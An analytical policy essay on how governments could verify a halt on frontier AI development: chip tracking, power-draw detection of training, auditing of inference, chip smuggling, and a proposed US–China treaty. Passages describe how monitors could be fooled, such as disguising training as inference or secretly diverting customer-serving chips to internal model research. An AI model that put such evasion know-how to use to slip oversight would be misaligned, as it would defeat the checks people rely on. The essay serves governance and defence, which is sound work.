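| Put location trackers on chips | Low | Chips that someone moves | Older chips without trackers |
| Gather chips in declared data centres | Medium | Any large cluster elsewhere | Forbidden work inside those centres |
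| Inspect data centres periodically | High | Missing or extra chips | What the chips did between visits |
| Monitor work at the data centre | High | Large training runs | Why someone is running a model |
| Build limits into chips | Low | Training above a set size | Training on older chips |
| Place auditors inside companies | Medium | Small experiments and internal use | Projects that staff conceal |
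| Watch researchers' computers | Medium | Human work on better training methods | Much of the research that models do |
| Protect whistleblowers | High | Secrets that many employees know | Secrets that very few know |

Inspectors have to locate advanced AI chips before they can monitor what the chips are used for. Locating them is feasible at the moment because a few factories make nearly all of them and most sit in relatively few large data centres. The technology for verifying a halt is weakest at determining what the chips are being used for.

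Verifying that a chip is off is much easier than verifying what a running chip is being used for. Barnett suggests that governments could, as a last resort, disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This would stop training, small experiments and research by models, but it would also stop every hospital, school and business from using the AI that ran on those chips. A halt that lets people keep using existing models would be far less disruptive but would need much better monitoring.

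Barnett and colleagues also describe a moratorium on making new AI chips. Rival countries could check compliance fairly easily, because chip factories are huge and there are only dozens of advanced ones. But developers could keep using the chips they already have, so in the short run a moratorium would do little about a research loop already running.

### Telling training from ordinary use

If a halt forbids training but allows customers to keep using existing models, inspectors have to tell the two apart. One method is to measure a chip's power draw over time. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of one Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.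 They also tried four ways of making training look like inference. A version of the detector built to resist such tricks caught at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases.

These are good laboratory results, but a 3% error rate is a problem at scale. If inspectors took one reading from each of 10,000 chips that were all serving customers, and the errors were spread evenly, they would get about 300 false alarms. Repeated readings would help only if the detector didn't misclassify the same legitimate work every time.

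Power monitoring might well mistake other computing for AI training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three detection rules on five kinds of work that resembled training, and every rule classed all five as training in at least 97% of cases. Two of the rules also missed one real form of training about half the time. A suspicious reading is therefore a reason to inspect a site, but weak evidence for punishing anyone. Measuring the power use of a whole building is even less informative. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling.

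Inspectors can combine several kinds of evidence, though. Cloud companies already record each customer's computing use for billing. A government could compare those records with the power readings and interview the engineers. Within its own borders, it could also punish people who falsify the records. For large training runs at known American data centres, these measures would probably be enough to verify a halt.

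### Why research by models is harder to see

A company can switch the same chips from answering customers' questions to running its own research. Both uses are inference, so even a perfect detector of training would not detect the switch.

Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips has agreed to stop using its models for research but may use 70,000 of the chips to serve customers. It secretly diverts 5% of those, or 3,500 chips. If each copy of its model needs eight chips, the developer can run more than 400 copies, and each copy can work on many tasks at once. Customers might notice slightly slower answers, or nothing at all.

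*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a cluster of AI chips and the outside world as raw evidence of how the chips are used. A cluster that runs heavy computation but exchanges little data with customers should be investigated further. But some customer tasks also run for hours with little traffic, and the paper does not settle which kinds of work a regulator should allow.

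Learning the purpose of the work requires reading what the model was asked to do, which exposes customers' private business and the developer's trade secrets. Even then, the purpose may be unclear, because a request to make a program run faster might come from a bank or from the developer's own research team.

Inspectors could instead verify that chips run only approved models, an option Barnett mentions, so they wouldn't have to judge each request. If the halt allowed only models too weak to speed up AI research much, it wouldn't matter who used them. But customers would lose access to the newest models too, because a developer could otherwise do its research through what looked like a customer account.

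A less disruptive compromise is to let customers keep the newest models but cap how much computing power the developer's own staff may use. Auditors would check accounts and talk to researchers. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could carry out these audits. The cap would miss some research, but a company would struggle to hide a large programme from on-site auditors.

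### How falling costs weaken a computing limit

As developers find better methods, a training run of a given size produces a more capable model, so a fixed limit on computing power gets weaker every year.

People sometimes exaggerate how fast this happens by confusing the cost of training a model with the cost of running one. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI's research, reports that the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The computing needed to train a model has probably fallen more slowly.

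*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. It explains that running costs fall faster because chips get cheaper, sellers cut their prices, and developers can spend more on training a small model so that it costs less to run. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye found that they fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold after two years.

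If the computing needed to train an equally capable model falls r-fold a year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ,

where C₀ is the amount needed today. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. The time until developers can train an equally dangerous one with 10²⁴, a hundredth as much, depends heavily on r:

| Yearly fall in training requirements | Time until 10²⁴ operations are enough |
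|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 4.7 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

The last two rows use the ends of Barnett's reported range. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) arrives at about 3.5-fold by a different method, which supports the lower end. AI-accelerated research could raise the rate. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress may come from growing computing budgets. If some methods help only in very large runs, a ban on such runs would also slow the erosion of the limit.

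A limit might therefore work for only one year, or for a few, before it needs adjusting. Officials need the power to lower it, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act would not give them that power.

The 13-fold figure matters once a dangerous model exists, because cheaper inference lets more people run an equally capable model. Epoch AI has found that the best open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. A halt on training would slow the fall in price, since new and smaller models account for part of it. The halt wouldn't help with models people had already downloaded, and few governments would want to inspect home computers.

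### Who continues abroad?

If only the United States halts, the delay can't exceed its lead over the nearest foreign developer, just as halting one developer gains no more than its lead over its rivals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think a US halt might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China stopped as well, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. On these figures, a two-year halt would gain about six months if the United States acted alone and roughly two years if China joined.

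The US government can try to lengthen its country's lead by denying chips to foreign developers. If shortages made Chinese companies work half as fast, those companies would need a year to close a six-month gap. A year-long halt would give US developers enough time to repair a shared defect, but Scher and colleagues think the world may need decades to make superintelligence safe.

### A treaty built around chips

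Scher and colleagues therefore propose an agreement led by the United States and China. It would regulate training by size:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

This is far stricter than any US proposal. The upper limit is a hundredth of the size at which the FRONTIER Act would apply. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, would have exceeded the upper limit about fourfold. The limits are low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

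Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Running at half their maximum speed, those chips would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the limit leaves little room for secret training. But if the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, then after two years the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about five months.

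To prevent this, the agreement would also ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable or undermines the monitoring. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Inspectors would interview them and check that any permitted training used only approved methods. People could keep using existing AI, and companies could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

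The agreement would take effect in stages, starting with information exchanges and other steps to build confidence. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run it until the danger had passed. One possible condition for lifting the restrictions is a record of alignment researchers solving problems over several years.

A serious weakness of the design, which its authors acknowledge, is that it mainly controls training and assumes that governments will act before AI can automate much of AI research. That assumption looks less safe in December 2026 than it did in 2025, because AI now appears to be speeding up Anthropic's research. If models can do the research, interviewing human researchers won't stop it, so inspectors would also have to control inference.

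Deleting the dangerous models wouldn't fully solve this problem, because nobody can prove a deletion was complete. Barnett notes that the weights of leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a small portable drive, and that ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines.

### Could a country hide enough chips?

The history of US export controls suggests that large numbers of AI chips could escape monitoring during a halt. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling went undetected. Publicly reported allegations alone add up to nearly 300,000, although courts haven't tested most of them.

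Several kinds of evidence suggest that restricted AI chips are being smuggled into China. US prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI servers to Chinese customers, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records to show that universities and research institutes had bought restricted chips through intermediaries. Kondi confirmed only 56 of these chips over about six months, but she counted only chips that the documents explicitly name.

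Even perfect tracking of shipments wouldn't show who used the chips. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to train models in data centres there. Chips can also change hands after a lawful sale. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

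Under a treaty limit as low as 10²⁴ operations, even small amounts of smuggled computing power matter. A hidden site with just 1% of the smuggled total could reach that limit in three and a half days, though it would need nearly a year to reach 10²⁶.

This evidence comes from a period when China had no reason to help, since selling the smuggled chips isn't illegal there. A Chinese government that wanted an agreement could search its own territory far more effectively than American customs officers can. American inspectors would still have to trust what it told them, and Chinese inspectors would likewise have to trust American accounts of military data centres.

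### What if a country refuses?

Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions and controls on the export of chips and chipmaking equipment. If those failed, members could use other means to disrupt the project. Barnett says more explicitly that extreme cases might require military force.

The milder measures would work best against countries with few chips. China has many, equal to roughly two million H100s at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's figures, and a country could also sign the agreement and then abandon it. If China's chips could all work on one training run, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in little more than a day. A real run would take much longer because the chips are spread over many sites and busy with other work, but other countries might still have only weeks or months to respond. Scher and colleagues admit that destroying the chips would give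 more warning, but their proposal keeps them so that people can go on using AI.

An attack on another nuclear power's data centre could start a war. That risk should be counted against the agreement, and it is hard to justify unless the danger from the forbidden project is extreme and well established.

Countries may also refuse inspections because inspectors would see military secrets. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive checks on nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. This shows that rivals can accept inspectors when they fear an arms race more than they fear exposing secrets. But nuclear inspectors could mostly rely on counting missiles and launchers, whereas AI inspectors would need to know what each cluster of chips was doing. Satellite images and electricity records could reveal an undeclared data centre without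 anyone entering it, but not what was running inside.

### Who would control the controllers?

Tracking researchers and gathering chips in monitored buildings would give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards.

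Their reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is reasonably likely to arrive soon. If it is decades away, governments would have monitored scientists for little benefit. The agreement has no end date, which makes this worse because officials who hold such powers rarely declare that the danger has passed. The agreement could instead expire after a few years unless its members renewed it based on new evidence. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would similarly require the Secretary of Commerce to justify each 90-day extension.

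Everyone outside the United States and China could also complain that those two governments would initially decide what the rest of the world may train. The paper defends this as a reflection of where AI development happens, and a small council can react faster. But a country that bears the burden without a vote has less reason to cooperate, and the agreement needs the cooperation of nearly every country.

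### What the Paris Call adds

On November 9, 2026, several governments and companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety. The developers that signed it promise to be able to shut down their own models, "including during training and internal use", according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). A ban on releases would cover neither stage. The signatories also commit to sharing warnings about serious incidents, which could help other countries decide when to check their own developers.

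The declaration doesn't say when a developer must use its shutdown mechanism, and no outsider has the power to do so. Developers will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that there are no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

The declaration's published text lists nine governments, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without the two leading AI powers, the declaration would be a poor basis for a global halt even if its terms were stricter. It is closer to the information exchanges that Scher and colleagues would start with.

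### Which hazards justify this apparatus?

Tracking large clusters wouldn't prevent misuse for hacking, because criminals could still run a downloaded model on a few chips. Domestic testing, restrictions on access and faster repairs would achieve more for much less money.

The most useful international rule against biological misuse would be a ban on publishing the weights of models that could help someone start a pandemic. Anyone can see when a developer has published weights, so other countries could enforce the ban without tracking chips. They would need a shared test to decide which models the ban covered.

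Chip monitoring is a justified response to loss of control only when the cause is a training method that several companies share and nobody knows how to correct. In that case, a halt on large training runs is justified, and the United States could probably verify one at home. A treaty becomes worthwhile if foreign developers are close to building models with the same problem.

AI-accelerated research is the best reason to build the full verification system, because stopping one company or one country gains so little time. It is also the activity that inspectors find hardest to detect. A government could start by placing auditors inside its country's few leading companies and limiting how those companies use their newest models, while it negotiated with other countries. The full agreement, with its surveillance of researchers and possible use of force, would need much stronger evidence that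 this research was close to producing systems nobody could control.

Registers of large data centres and new chip sales are worth starting before anyone has that evidence. They cost little compared with a halt, and every month without them adds to the number of unregistered chips that inspectors would later have to find.
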